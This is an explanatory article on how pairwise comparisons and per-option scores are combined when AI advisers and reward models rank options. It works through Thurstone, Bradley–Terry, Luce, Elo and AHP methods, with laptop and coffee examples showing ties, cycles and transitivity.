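# How AI advisers should combine pairwise comparisons and per-option scores when they recommend among alternatives

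## What are pairwise comparisons and per-option scores?

An AI adviser is an AI system that helps people choose among options, such as flats, flights, laptops or drafts of a letter, by judging them and recommending one. It can judge the options in two ways. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two options is better, made by looking at both together. A per-option score, which the technical literature calls a "pointwise score", is a number given to one option judged on its own.

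Per-option scores and pairwise comparisons can disagree. A judge who scores one hotel 8 and another 6 may still pick the second when seeing both at once. Comparisons may also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no list of scores can reproduce. An adviser that uses both kinds of judgment needs a rule for combining them, and a sensible rule depends on what information each kind can convey.

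### Where AI advisers use them

Most of today's AI advisers are built on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. Without further training, an LLM is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers make it helpful partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a model by making the outputs that earned a high reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

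In the middle step, a person reads a question with two answers and picks one. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one. This turns comparisons into per-option scores. Developers could ask people for the numbers directly, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for not doing so, which is that the numbers are inconsistent. Scores can also be converted into comparisons. Lambert mentions UltraFeedback, a well-known training set whose makers paired the highest-rated answer to a question with a randomly picked lower-rated one.

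Developers also use language models to grade the work of other language models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and distinguished two formats that have since become standard. In pairwise comparison, the LLM judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score. The prompts are short. For example, the single-answer prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation, and the pairwise prompt asks for A, B or TIE, with TIE reserved for answers the judge cannot tell apart.

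AI assistants also rank options for users. Observer's *A.I. Is Rewriting Travel Discovery. Can Booking Platforms Keep Up?* (2026) describes travellers who choose a hotel with a chatbot and go to a booking site only to pay, so the chatbot influences which hotels they consider at all. Travel companies now supply chatbots with priced options through built-in apps, although in the tests behind Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), ChatGPT at first responded that it could not use apps the testers had already connected. RentCafe, a rental platform, offers an app in ChatGPT that returns flats matching a renter's description, along with ratings by verified residents. Those ratings are a clear example of per-option scores, because residents rate their own building without seeing the rival listings. The renter, however, has to compare one flat with another.

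### Order and amount

Ordinal information gives only the order of the options. Cardinal information also gives an amount, such as how good an option is or how much better it is than another. A bare comparison is ordinal, and people usually intend a score to be cardinal, but comparisons and scores don't correspond to ordinal and cardinal information as closely as this suggests.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of question. They give an LLM a person's description of what he or she wants and ask it about flights, apartments or hotel rooms. An item query asks for the most the person would pay for one item, which is a per-option score in dollars. An offer-pair query, which is a pairwise comparison, shows two items with their listed prices and asks how far the second price would have to move before the person no longer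 cared which offer to take. Ford and colleagues assume that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, which relates the answers to the two questions.

A pairwise comparison can include an amount if someone asks for it. Suppose a renter would pay at most $1,800 for a flat listed at $1,500 and at most $1,900 for one listed at $1,700. The first flat is worth $300 more to the renter than it costs, and the second is worth $200 more. The renter's offer-pair answer would then be minus $100, because the second flat would have to be $100 cheaper to be as good a deal as the first. The minus sign is the ordinal part, which shows that the renter prefers the first flat, and the 100 is the cardinal part, which shows by how much.

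People who collect pairwise comparisons often discard the strength of each preference. Lambert reports that labellers in some early RLHF work rated each preference on an eight-step scale, from much better on one side to much better on the other, and that the developers kept only which option was preferred before training the reward model. Strength can also be estimated indirectly from choices alone. *PriceBench* (2026) tests 28 LLMs as booking agents. Each LLM only chooses between two hotels, but the prices vary from pair to pair, so a statistical model fitted to the choices can estimate how many dollars the LLM will pay for one more point of review score.

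Scores may be less cardinal than they look. On a five-point scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, but averaging the scores assumes that it is.

### What each form gives and lacks

A pairwise comparison needs no scale, so a generous reviewer and a severe one can agree on which of two essays is better even if one scores them 9 and 8 and the other 5 and 4. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes the problem with direct scores as one of calibration, because evaluators have biases that can drift over time, and some inflate their scores while others hold back. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, found this problem in reviews of scientific papers, where scales differ between conferences, years and criteria. A model trained on the scores tends to pick up the habits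 of one venue, so they trained theirs to compare papers instead. People also seem to find comparing easier. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In a variety of tasks, they found that comparisons were less noisy per answer than scores and typically quicker to give, but that each comparison typically yielded less information than a score.

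A pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either option is good. Lambert notes that in training data, the chosen answer is only better than the one shown beside it, and both may be wrong. Reward models trained on such pairs have a similar limitation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the standard way of training on pairs constrains only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well, so a reward of 3 means nothing without the rewards that other answers to the same question received. The limitation also affects the paper-ranking system of Zheng, Yao and colleagues, which accepts the papers that rank above a preset cutoff and therefore accepts as many from a weak batch as from a strong one of the same size.

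A score can show whether an option meets a threshold, provided that its scale has a fixed meaning. A renter may want to know if none of the flats is worth taking, and a teacher may have to mark one student's solution with no other to compare it with. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies the second case, in which an LLM judge marks a student's mathematics against a rubric and a reference answer. It lists grading and educational feedback among the uses that need absolute judgments. Comparisons can show whether any option meets a threshold only if the list includes "take none of them" as an option. The item query of Ford and colleagues includes that option implicitly, because a maximum price measures the item against not buying it.

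A threshold needs a stable scale. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, which makes an 80 from last year's judge a poor guide to an 80 from this year's. They add that single-answer grading may miss small differences between two answers. This is partly because judges cluster their scores around a few values. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), one LLM judge scored written descriptions of how a simulated lander had fared, giving 0 to 274 of them and 9 to another 731. Half of the pairs that the researchers formed from these scores were ties, compared with 2.7% when the same judge ranked the descriptions against each other.

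### The cost in questions

Scoring *n* options takes *n* questions. Comparing every pair takes *n*(*n*−1)/2, because each option can be paired with *n*−1 others and *n*(*n*−1) counts every pair twice.

| Options | Questions for scores | Questions for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 |

A shortlist of three options needs three judgements in either format, but comparing every pair of flats in a city takes far more judgements than scoring each flat once. The number of comparisons doubles if the adviser asks about each pair in both orders, as *PriceBench* does with its hotels, to guard against a judge that favours whichever option comes first.

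The cost of comparing every pair depends on who judges them. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, and one from a capable AI model costs less than a cent. Judging all pairs of a hundred options would therefore cost about $5,000 or more with people and less than $50 with a model. The growth in the number of pairs is a problem when the task is to rank a long list, but mostly not in RLHF, where a labeller who sees two answers to a question has only one pair to judge.

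Not every pair has to be compared. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes sorting the answers with Heapsort, which needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons. For a hundred options, that means hundreds of comparisons instead of thousands. Once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, the algorithm assumes that A would beat C and skips that comparison. Zheng, Yao and colleagues use only a chosen fraction of the pairs, mainly papers on similar topics. They check that the network of similar papers from which they draw those pairs is connected, because otherwise the papers could fall into separate groups with no comparisons to show how one group ranks against another. They then estimate one quality score per paper with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning wins and losses into scores.

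### Completeness, transitivity, ties and cycles

Sorting relies on preferences being transitive, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or considers them equally good. As Ford and colleagues note, economists have long known that complete and transitive preferences over a list of options can always be written as a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options.

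A tie is a verdict that two options are equally good. Having no verdict is a failure of completeness, but records of comparisons often don't distinguish the two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ask their judge about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie when the two verdicts conflict. A tie in their data can therefore mean that the answers were equally good or that the judge was responding to their order. Some interfaces don't allow ties. An eight-step scale, for example, has no midpoint, so a labeller who sees no difference must still favour one option.

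A cycle is a set of comparisons that goes in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. It breaks transitivity, and no list of scores can reproduce it, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Cycles can arise whether or not the judges are confused.

### Three laptops and ten people

Ten people each rank three laptops, A, B and C, from best to worst. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and three rank them C, A, B. Each ranking is complete and transitive, with no ties, gaps or cycles.

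In the pairwise count, A beats B by seven to three. The four people in the largest group and the three who put C first prefer A to B, and only the three who put B first disagree. The other two pairs go the same way.

| Pair | Result | Who prefers the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 7–3 | the A>B>C and C>A>B groups |
| B against C | B wins 7–3 | the A>B>C and B>C>A groups |
| C against A | C wins 6–4 | the B>C>A and C>A>B groups |

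The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose an office will buy ten laptops of the same model, and an adviser has to name the model. If it names A, six of the ten people would rather have C. If it names B, seven would rather have A, and if it names C, seven would rather have B. An LLM judge asked about each pair ten times could produce the same three results, but they would not come from ten people with consistent rankings. The rankings also contain no per-option scores. The counts would be the same whether all ten people were delighted with all three laptops or thought none of them worth the money.

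## How are comparisons turned into scores?

The three laptop results form a cycle, and the methods for turning comparisons into scores are easier to follow when the results agree with one another. Suppose instead that an office is choosing among three coffees, X, Y and Z. Six people taste and compare X with Y, and four of them prefer X. Twenty people compare Y with Z, and sixteen prefer Y. Nobody compares X with Z.

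### Counting wins

The simplest method is to count wins. Y has 18 wins, and X and Z have 4 each, but Y took part in far more tastings than X. Dividing wins by tastings gives Y 69%, X 67% and Z 20%. Y still ranks above X, although the people who tasted both preferred X by two to one. This is because most of Y's wins came against Z, the least-liked coffee, which was never compared with X.

The share of comparisons an option wins is a fairer score when every option is compared with every other equally often. An option's average share of wins against all the others is its Borda score. When some pairs are compared more often than others, the scoring method has to account for how strong the options in each comparison are.

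### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one method in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He noted that a person who judges the same two samples repeatedly does not always give the same verdict, and concluded that the impression a sample makes must fluctuate around a typical value. On each occasion, the person prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression. The closer two samples are in quality, the more often the verdict flips, so the frequency of flips measures how far apart they are.

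Thurstone described five versions of the model. In the simplest, Case V, every option's impressions fluctuate equally, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The distance between two options is then

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed share of wins below it. For X against Y, the share is 4/6, x is 0.43 and the distance is 0.61. For Y against Z, the share is 16/20, x is 0.84 and the distance is 1.19. Adding the distances puts X 1.80 above Z, which implies that about 90% of tasters would prefer X to Z, a pair nobody has tried.

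The model describes one person judging many times. Thurstone extended it to many people judging once each, which he thought was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. The ten laptop buyers fall into three blocs, each with its own firm ranking, so they look like the kind of exception he had in mind.

### The Bradley–Terry model

In both Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, presents them as members of one family. A normal curve turns the difference into a probability in Thurstone's model, and a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape, does so in Bradley and Terry's. Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If option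 *i* has score *s*ᵢ, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*ᵢ + e^*s*ⱼ) = σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*)

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). In this model, the log-odds that *i* beats *j* are *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. The strength π = e^*s* is often easier to work with, because the odds that *i* beats *j* are then πᵢ/πⱼ. For example, an option with strength 8 has 2-to-1 odds of beating one with strength 4.

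To fit the model, statisticians look for the scores that would have made the observed results most probable. Write *w*ᵢⱼ for the number of times *i* beat *j*. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the results together, is the product of P(*i* beats *j*) raised to the power *w*ᵢⱼ, over every ordered pair. The scores that maximise it satisfy one equation for each option, which follows from the derivation by Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*:

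observed wins of *i* = sum over *j* of (comparisons between *i* and *j*) × P(*i* beats *j*)

In words, the model's expected number of wins for each option must equal the number it actually had.

This is enough to fit the coffees by hand. X had 4 wins in 6 tastings, all against Y, so P(X beats Y) must be 4/6 and X must be twice as strong as Y. Z had 4 wins in 20, all against Y, so Y must be four times as strong as Z. Strengths of 8, 4 and 1 satisfy both conditions. They also give Y the right total of 18 expected wins, with 6 × 1/3 = 2 against X and 20 × 4/5 = 16 against Z.

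| Coffee | Wins | Share of wins | Thurstone scale value | Bradley–Terry strength | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 of 6 | 67% | 1.80 | 8 | 2.08 |
| Y | 18 of 26 | 69% | 1.19 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Z | 4 of 20 | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

X is now ahead of Y. The predicted share for X against Z is 8/9, or 89%, almost the same as Thurstone's 90%. If nine more people tasted X against Z and eight preferred X, the scores would not change. If only five preferred X, no scores could match all three pairs, and the fitted scores would only approximate the results. The same happens when the results form a cycle.

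Larger data sets need a computer. Zermelo's procedure starts with a guess for each option's strength. It then repeatedly replaces each strength with the option's wins divided by the sum, over its opponents, of n/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where n is the number of comparisons between the two options. Starting with every coffee at 1, the first round gives X 1.33, Y 1.38 and Z 0.40. These are exactly twice the win shares, so Y still leads. The second round gives 1.81, 1.34 and 0.36. X moves ahead because its opponent, Y, is stronger than average. Further rounds bring the ratios closer to 8:4:1. Newman rearranged the formula and reached the same answers over a hundred times faster on some data. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also suggests that his version is more efficient.

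A best fit does not always exist. If all six tasters had preferred X to Y, X would be unbeaten, and raising its score would always make the results slightly more probable, so the score would grow without limit. Newman states that, in general, a best fit requires a chain of wins from every option to every other. To keep the scores finite when wins are one-sided, he adds a mild starting assumption that an option's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

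### Luce's choice rule

People often choose among more than two options, and in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule for such choices. Each option has a positive value, and the probability of choosing it is its value divided by the sum of the values of all the options on the list. When the list has two options, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model. With the strengths above as values, an office worker offered all three coffees would take X with probability 8/13, Y with probability 4/13 and Z with probability 1/13.

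Thurstone's model gives exactly Luce's probabilities if the fluctuating impressions follow a lopsided curve called the double exponential instead of the normal curve (Yellott, 1977, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*). For pairs, these probabilities are so close to those of Case V that the two models are hard to tell apart from data, as with the 89% and 90% for the coffees. Choosing between them is therefore mostly a matter of convenience.

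Luce's rule handles near-duplicates badly, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version of his example with a train and three buses that differ only in colour. A traveller choosing between the train and any one bus takes the bus 60% of the time. The colour doesn't matter to the traveller, so when all four are offered, the traveller still takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Luce's rule, applied to the pairwise results, would predict only 18% for the train. Bradley–Terry scores can therefore be right about every pair and still mislead about a list, for example one that shows the same hotel room under three names.

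### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess, where results arrive one game at a time. Before a game between A and B, the ratings R imply an expected result for A:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After a game between A and B, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, E is A's expected result, and K sets how fast ratings move. B's rating changes by the opposite amount. For example, a player rated 1600 who faces one rated 1400 has an expected result of 0.76, so with K at 32, a win adds about 8 points to the higher-rated player's rating and a loss subtracts about 24.

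The formula for E is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. X's odds of eight to one over Z would be a lead of 361 points. Elo's own version used the normal curve, according to *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), but practically everyone now uses the logistic one. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes the update as stochastic gradient descent, which improves the model's fit by taking a small step after each data point. Elo's steps have a fixed size, so the ratings never settle on the best fit.

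Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. If two players start at 1000 and beat each other once, the winner of the second game ends about 3 points ahead, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit rates them equally. Favouring recent results makes more sense for chess players, whose skill changes, than for language models, which, as *PARIKSHA* (2024) notes, do not change between comparisons unless someone trains them further. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, switched from Elo updates to a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) reports that the ratings became significantly more stable.

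### The reward-model loss

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports that Chatbot Arena compares 130 language models, with an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. Reward models have far fewer comparisons per answer. Labellers typically see each answer in only one pair, so *N* answers come with *N*/2 comparisons. Fitting a separate score to each answer would be useless, because each winner would be unbeaten and its score would have no upper limit.

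Developers instead make the score a function of the text. Sports analysts do something similar when they estimate a new team's strength from its players or its funding before it has played a match. In a reward model, a neural network reads the question and an answer and outputs a number *r*. The probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is σ(*r*_winner − *r*_loser), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training maximises the product of these probabilities over all the pairs, which is the same as minimising the sum of

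−log σ(*r*_winner − *r*_loser)

This quantity, the reward-model loss, is 0.69 when the network gives both answers the same number, 0.13 when the winner's number is 2 higher and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. In each training step, the push to widen the gap is proportional to 1 − σ(*r*_winner − *r*_loser). This is Elo's "result minus expected result", but it adjusts the network's internal parameters instead of two ratings.

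All answers share those parameters, so one comparison changes the scores of many similar texts. A reward model can therefore score an answer nobody has judged, but it can also spread a mistake to many answers. If the longer answer happened to win in most training pairs, the network may give high scores to any long answer.

Sun and colleagues explain that this use of the formula assumes that each answer has one fixed true value, that each labeller sees that value with some personal bias, and that the difference between a labeller's biases on two answers follows the logistic curve. Disagreement between labellers therefore counts as noise around a shared value, even when it comes from different tastes.

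### What the numbers mean

As with rewards, only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 0 doesn't mean that an option is worthless. Cattelan illustrates this with 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities where they might spend a semester. She fits Thurstone's model with Stockholm set to 0, which puts Paris at 0.561 and London at 0.982. The difference of 0.421 implies that 66% of students prefer London to Paris. In the raw data, 186 students preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided students evenly also gives London 66%.

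The unit of the scores depends on how consistently people judge. Suppose the tasters paid closer attention and preferred X to Y nine times in ten instead of four times in six. The gap between X and Y would more than triple, from 0.69 to 2.20, although the coffees were the same. A gap in scores reflects both how different the options are and how reliably people can tell them apart, and the comparisons alone do not separate the two. Anyone adding ordinary ratings to the fit has to account for this difference in units.

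Scores from two sets of comparisons can be related only if at least one option appears in both sets. Zheng, Yao and colleagues had to avoid unconnected sets when they ranked papers. The same problem arises in reward models when labellers only compare answers to the same question. Each question then has its own arbitrary zero point, so the data do not determine whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher score than a good answer to another. The model still scores both answers, but the difference between their scores depends on how it happens to generalise.

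### Does a reward model need Bradley–Terry?

A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers needs scores that rank them correctly, but doesn't need accurate probabilities. Any transformation that keeps the order of the scores also keeps the same answer on top. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model has to be "order consistent" and that the Bradley–Terry loss is only one way to achieve this.

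One way to turn comparisons into scores is to train an ordinary classifier. Developers split each pair into two separate examples, labeling one answer "won" and the other "lost". The classifier learns to predict the label from an answer's text, and its log-odds of "won" become that answer's score. Because the classifier processes each answer separately, developers can use standard classification software.

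The researchers compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models, rather than human labellers, supplied the "true" score of each answer. The researchers generated comparisons from those scores with error rates set between 5% and 38%, a range they regard as realistic for people. To test a newly trained reward model, they had it choose the best of 500 answers to a question and checked the true score of its choice. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

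They also found that comparing answers to different questions improved the reward models. Two answers by one language model to the same question are often about equally good, so a noisy judge easily gets their order wrong. Answers to different questions tend to differ more in quality. The gain was largest where the answers to a single question were most alike. Such comparisons would also connect the separate scales described above. However, the judge was simulated, so the results don't show whether people can make these comparisons, such as deciding whether a poem is better than a tax calculation.

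The results are good evidence that choosing the best answer does not require the Bradley–Terry loss. They are weaker evidence about human preferences, because the simulated judges had a true score for every answer and differed from it only by error. Some uses also need more than the order of the answers. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 5 on one scale and 0, 4 and 5 on another. The order is the same, but an even gamble between the worst and best answers averages 2.5, which is better than the middle answer on the first scale and worse on the second. Reinforcement learning averages rewards in this way, so it depends on the size of the differences, as does an adviser that weighs quality against price.

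### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Decision analysts, who help organisations with choices such as where to build a factory, have their own standard method for turning comparisons into scores, the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The decision-maker judges how many times better one option is than another, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely better), instead of only saying which is better.

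The ratios go into a square table with a row and a column for each option. If X is twice as good as Y, the entry in X's row and Y's column is 2, and the entry in Y's row and X's column is 1/2. Saaty takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector, a list of positive numbers with one for each option. Multiplying each entry in an option's row by the weight of that column's option and adding the results gives the row option's own weight times a constant λ, which is the same for every row. A favourable ratio against a heavily weighted option therefore raises an option's weight more, as a win over a strong opponent does in the Bradley–Terry fit.

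With *n* options and consistent ratios, λ equals *n*. Inconsistency makes it larger. Saaty's consistency index is (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1), and the consistency ratio divides this by the average index of randomly filled tables, which is about 0.58 for three options. He advised people to reconsider their judgments if the ratio exceeds about 0.10. Suppose a taster calls coffee X twice as good as Y, Y four times as good as Z, and X five times as good as Z. To be consistent, the taster would have to call X eight times as good as Z. The weights are 57%, 33% and 10%, and the consistency ratio is 0.02, well below Saaty's threshold. If the taster instead rates the coffees in a cycle, with X twice as good as Y, Y twice as good as Z, and Z twice as good as X, the ratio is 0.43, well above it.

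In a full analysis, the person repeats this for every criterion, such as price or comfort, and weights the criteria in the same way. An option's overall score is the weighted sum of its scores on the criteria. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that this step can reverse the order of two options when another is added. In their example, three options, here called P, Q and R, stand in the ratios 1:9:1 on one criterion, 9:1:1 on a second and 8:9:1 on a third, and the criteria have equal weight. Q comes first with 0.47, followed by P with 0.45 and R with 0.08. If an exact copy of Q is added, P leads with 0.37, and Q and its copy have 0.29 each, although no judgment about P or Q has changed.

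The reversal happens because the options' weights on each criterion must add up to 1, so the copy takes a large share where Q is strong and only a small share where P is strong. Belton and Gear proposed giving the best option on each criterion a weight of 1 and scaling the others relative to it. Q then leads P by 0.70 to 0.67 with or without the copy.

Saaty and Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that rank reversal can be legitimate, because an option's worth may depend on what else is available, including how many others are like it. That is plausible for a painting, which may lose its appeal once copies are on sale, but much less so for the office coffee, since a second packet of Y does not make X taste better. Saaty later added a version of the AHP that scales scores relative to the best option on each criterion, as Belton and Gear had suggested. In this version, adding a copy of an option no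 longer reverses the ranking, but a new option that is the best on some criterion can still reverse the order of two old ones.

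## When can one score per option reproduce every comparison?

The Bradley–Terry scores for the three coffees reproduced both tasting results exactly, but no scores can do that for the three laptops. Whether scores can reproduce the comparisons also depends on how much they have to reproduce. The least demanding goal is that the winner of each pair has the higher score. A stricter goal involves preference probabilities, the shares of people (or of repeated answers) that favour one option over another. Of any two options, the one with the higher score should have at least as high a preference probability against any third option. The strictest goal is that the scores give every preference probability exactly through a formula such as Bradley and Terry's.

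### Matching the winner of each pair

For a finite list, complete and transitive preferences always have matching scores. An option's score can be the number of options on the list, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If someone prefers X to Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so X's count is no lower than Y's. X's count also includes X itself, and Y's doesn't, so X's is higher. If X and Y are equally good, transitivity applies in both directions, so their counts are equal.

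If coffee X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z, their counts are 3, 2 and 1. The three laptops form a cycle, so each is at least as good as itself and one other. All three therefore score 2, although no pair is tied, and no other list of scores can reproduce the cycle either.

If no pair is tied, an adviser can rule out cycles by checking every set of three options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

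Counting doesn't work for an infinite set of options. Debreu proved in 1954 that a score still exists if preferences are also continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change to an option never reverses a clear preference. A renter who always takes the safer flat, and looks at the rent only when two flats are equally safe, violates this condition. If safety and rent can take any value on a continuous scale, no single number per flat can represent the renter's preferences. Chipman showed in *The Foundations of Utility* (1960) that a list of numbers per flat can, if the lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry and then by the next. An adviser's shortlist is finite, so one number per flat is enough even for this renter.

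### Matching the order of the preference probabilities

Write p(X,Y) for the share that prefers X to Y, and suppose that p(X,Y) and p(Y,Z) are both at least one half. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) lists three versions of transitivity for such shares, which differ in how large p(X,Z) has to be:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: p(X,Z) is at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: p(X,Z) is at least the smaller of p(X,Y) and p(Y,Z).
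- Strong stochastic transitivity: p(X,Z) is at least the larger of the two.

The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. In the coffee example, 67% preferred X to Y and 80% preferred Y to Z. Suppose nine people now taste X against Z.

| Tasters who prefer X to Z | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Exact Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 (44%) | no | no | no | no |
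| 5 of 9 (56%) | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 of 9 (78%) | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8 of 9 (89%) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 of 9 (100%) | yes | yes | yes | no |

Matching the winners requires weak transitivity, because it guarantees a ranking, possibly with ties. A small sample may not show whether it holds. If an LLM judge had no real preference between laptops A and C, at least six of ten answers would still favour C 38% of the time. The test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) starts by assuming that transitivity fails and accepts a ranking only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

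Matching the order requires strong transitivity. Suppose X ranks above Y. Under strong transitivity, X does at least as well as Y against any third option Z. If Z ranks below Y, this follows directly from the definition. If Z ranks above X, strong transitivity means that Z does at least as well against Y as against X, so Y does no better against Z than X does. If Z ranks between them, X wins at least half of its comparisons with Z, and Y wins at most half.

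People can violate strong transitivity without their preferences forming a cycle. Among Cattelan's 303 students in Vienna, 51.7% preferred St. Gallen to Barcelona and 63.5% preferred Barcelona to Stockholm, with undecided students split evenly. St. Gallen was preferred to Stockholm by 59.4%, which satisfies moderate transitivity but is about four points below the 63.5% that strong transitivity requires. That shortfall is small enough to be chance. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes strong transitivity as very demanding, and finds that when people choose only between pairs, moderate transitivity is enough for their choices to count as maximally rational by its measure.

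According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), statisticians who assume the strong condition can estimate the whole table of preference probabilities, with an error that shrinks as the number of options grows. Assuming only the moderate or weak condition doesn't allow meaningful estimates.

Even strong transitivity doesn't guarantee that a larger gap in scores always means a larger share of wins. Suppose judges compare four essays. D beats E in 70% of comparisons, E beats F in 60%, F beats G in 60%, D beats F in 75%, E beats G in 80%, and D beats G in 90%. These results satisfy strong transitivity. If shares depended only on gaps and rose with them, the gap from D to E would be larger than the gap from F to G, because 70% is more than 60%. Adding the gap from E to F to both would make the gap from D to F larger than the gap from E to G. But D beats F less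 often (75%) than E beats G (80%), so no curve that gives larger shares for larger gaps, including Thurstone's, can fit these results.

### Matching the exact probabilities

In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores, so adding them up around the three laptops gives

(*s*_A − *s*_B) + (*s*_B − *s*_C) + (*s*_C − *s*_A) = 0

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of *i* over *j* equal *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ, so the log-odds around every closed loop sum to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. The converse is also true. If every loop sums to zero, we can give A a score of 0 and every other option a score equal to its log-odds of beating A. For any two other options *i* and *j*, the loop through *i*, *j* and A then makes the log-odds of *i* over *j* equal to *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ, as the model requires.

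For the laptops, the log-odds are ln(7/3) = 0.847 for A over B, the same for B over C, and ln(6/4) = 0.405 for C over A. They sum to 2.10, but an exact fit requires zero. Thurstone's model can't fit the laptops exactly either, because its distances on the normal curve should also sum to zero, and they sum to 0.52 + 0.52 + 0.25 = 1.30. In any model of this type, a share above one half means a positive gap between scores, and three positive gaps can't sum to zero.

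The 2.10 is also the logarithm of how many times as likely the answers are to form one circle as the opposite one. Suppose the office picks one of the ten people at random for each of the three questions. The answers form the circle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 29.4%, and the opposite circle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 3.6%. The first is 8.2 times as likely as the second, and the natural logarithm of 8.2 is 2.10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both circles would be equally likely, so an occasional circle among noisy answers is compatible with the model, but a clear tendency towards one direction is not.

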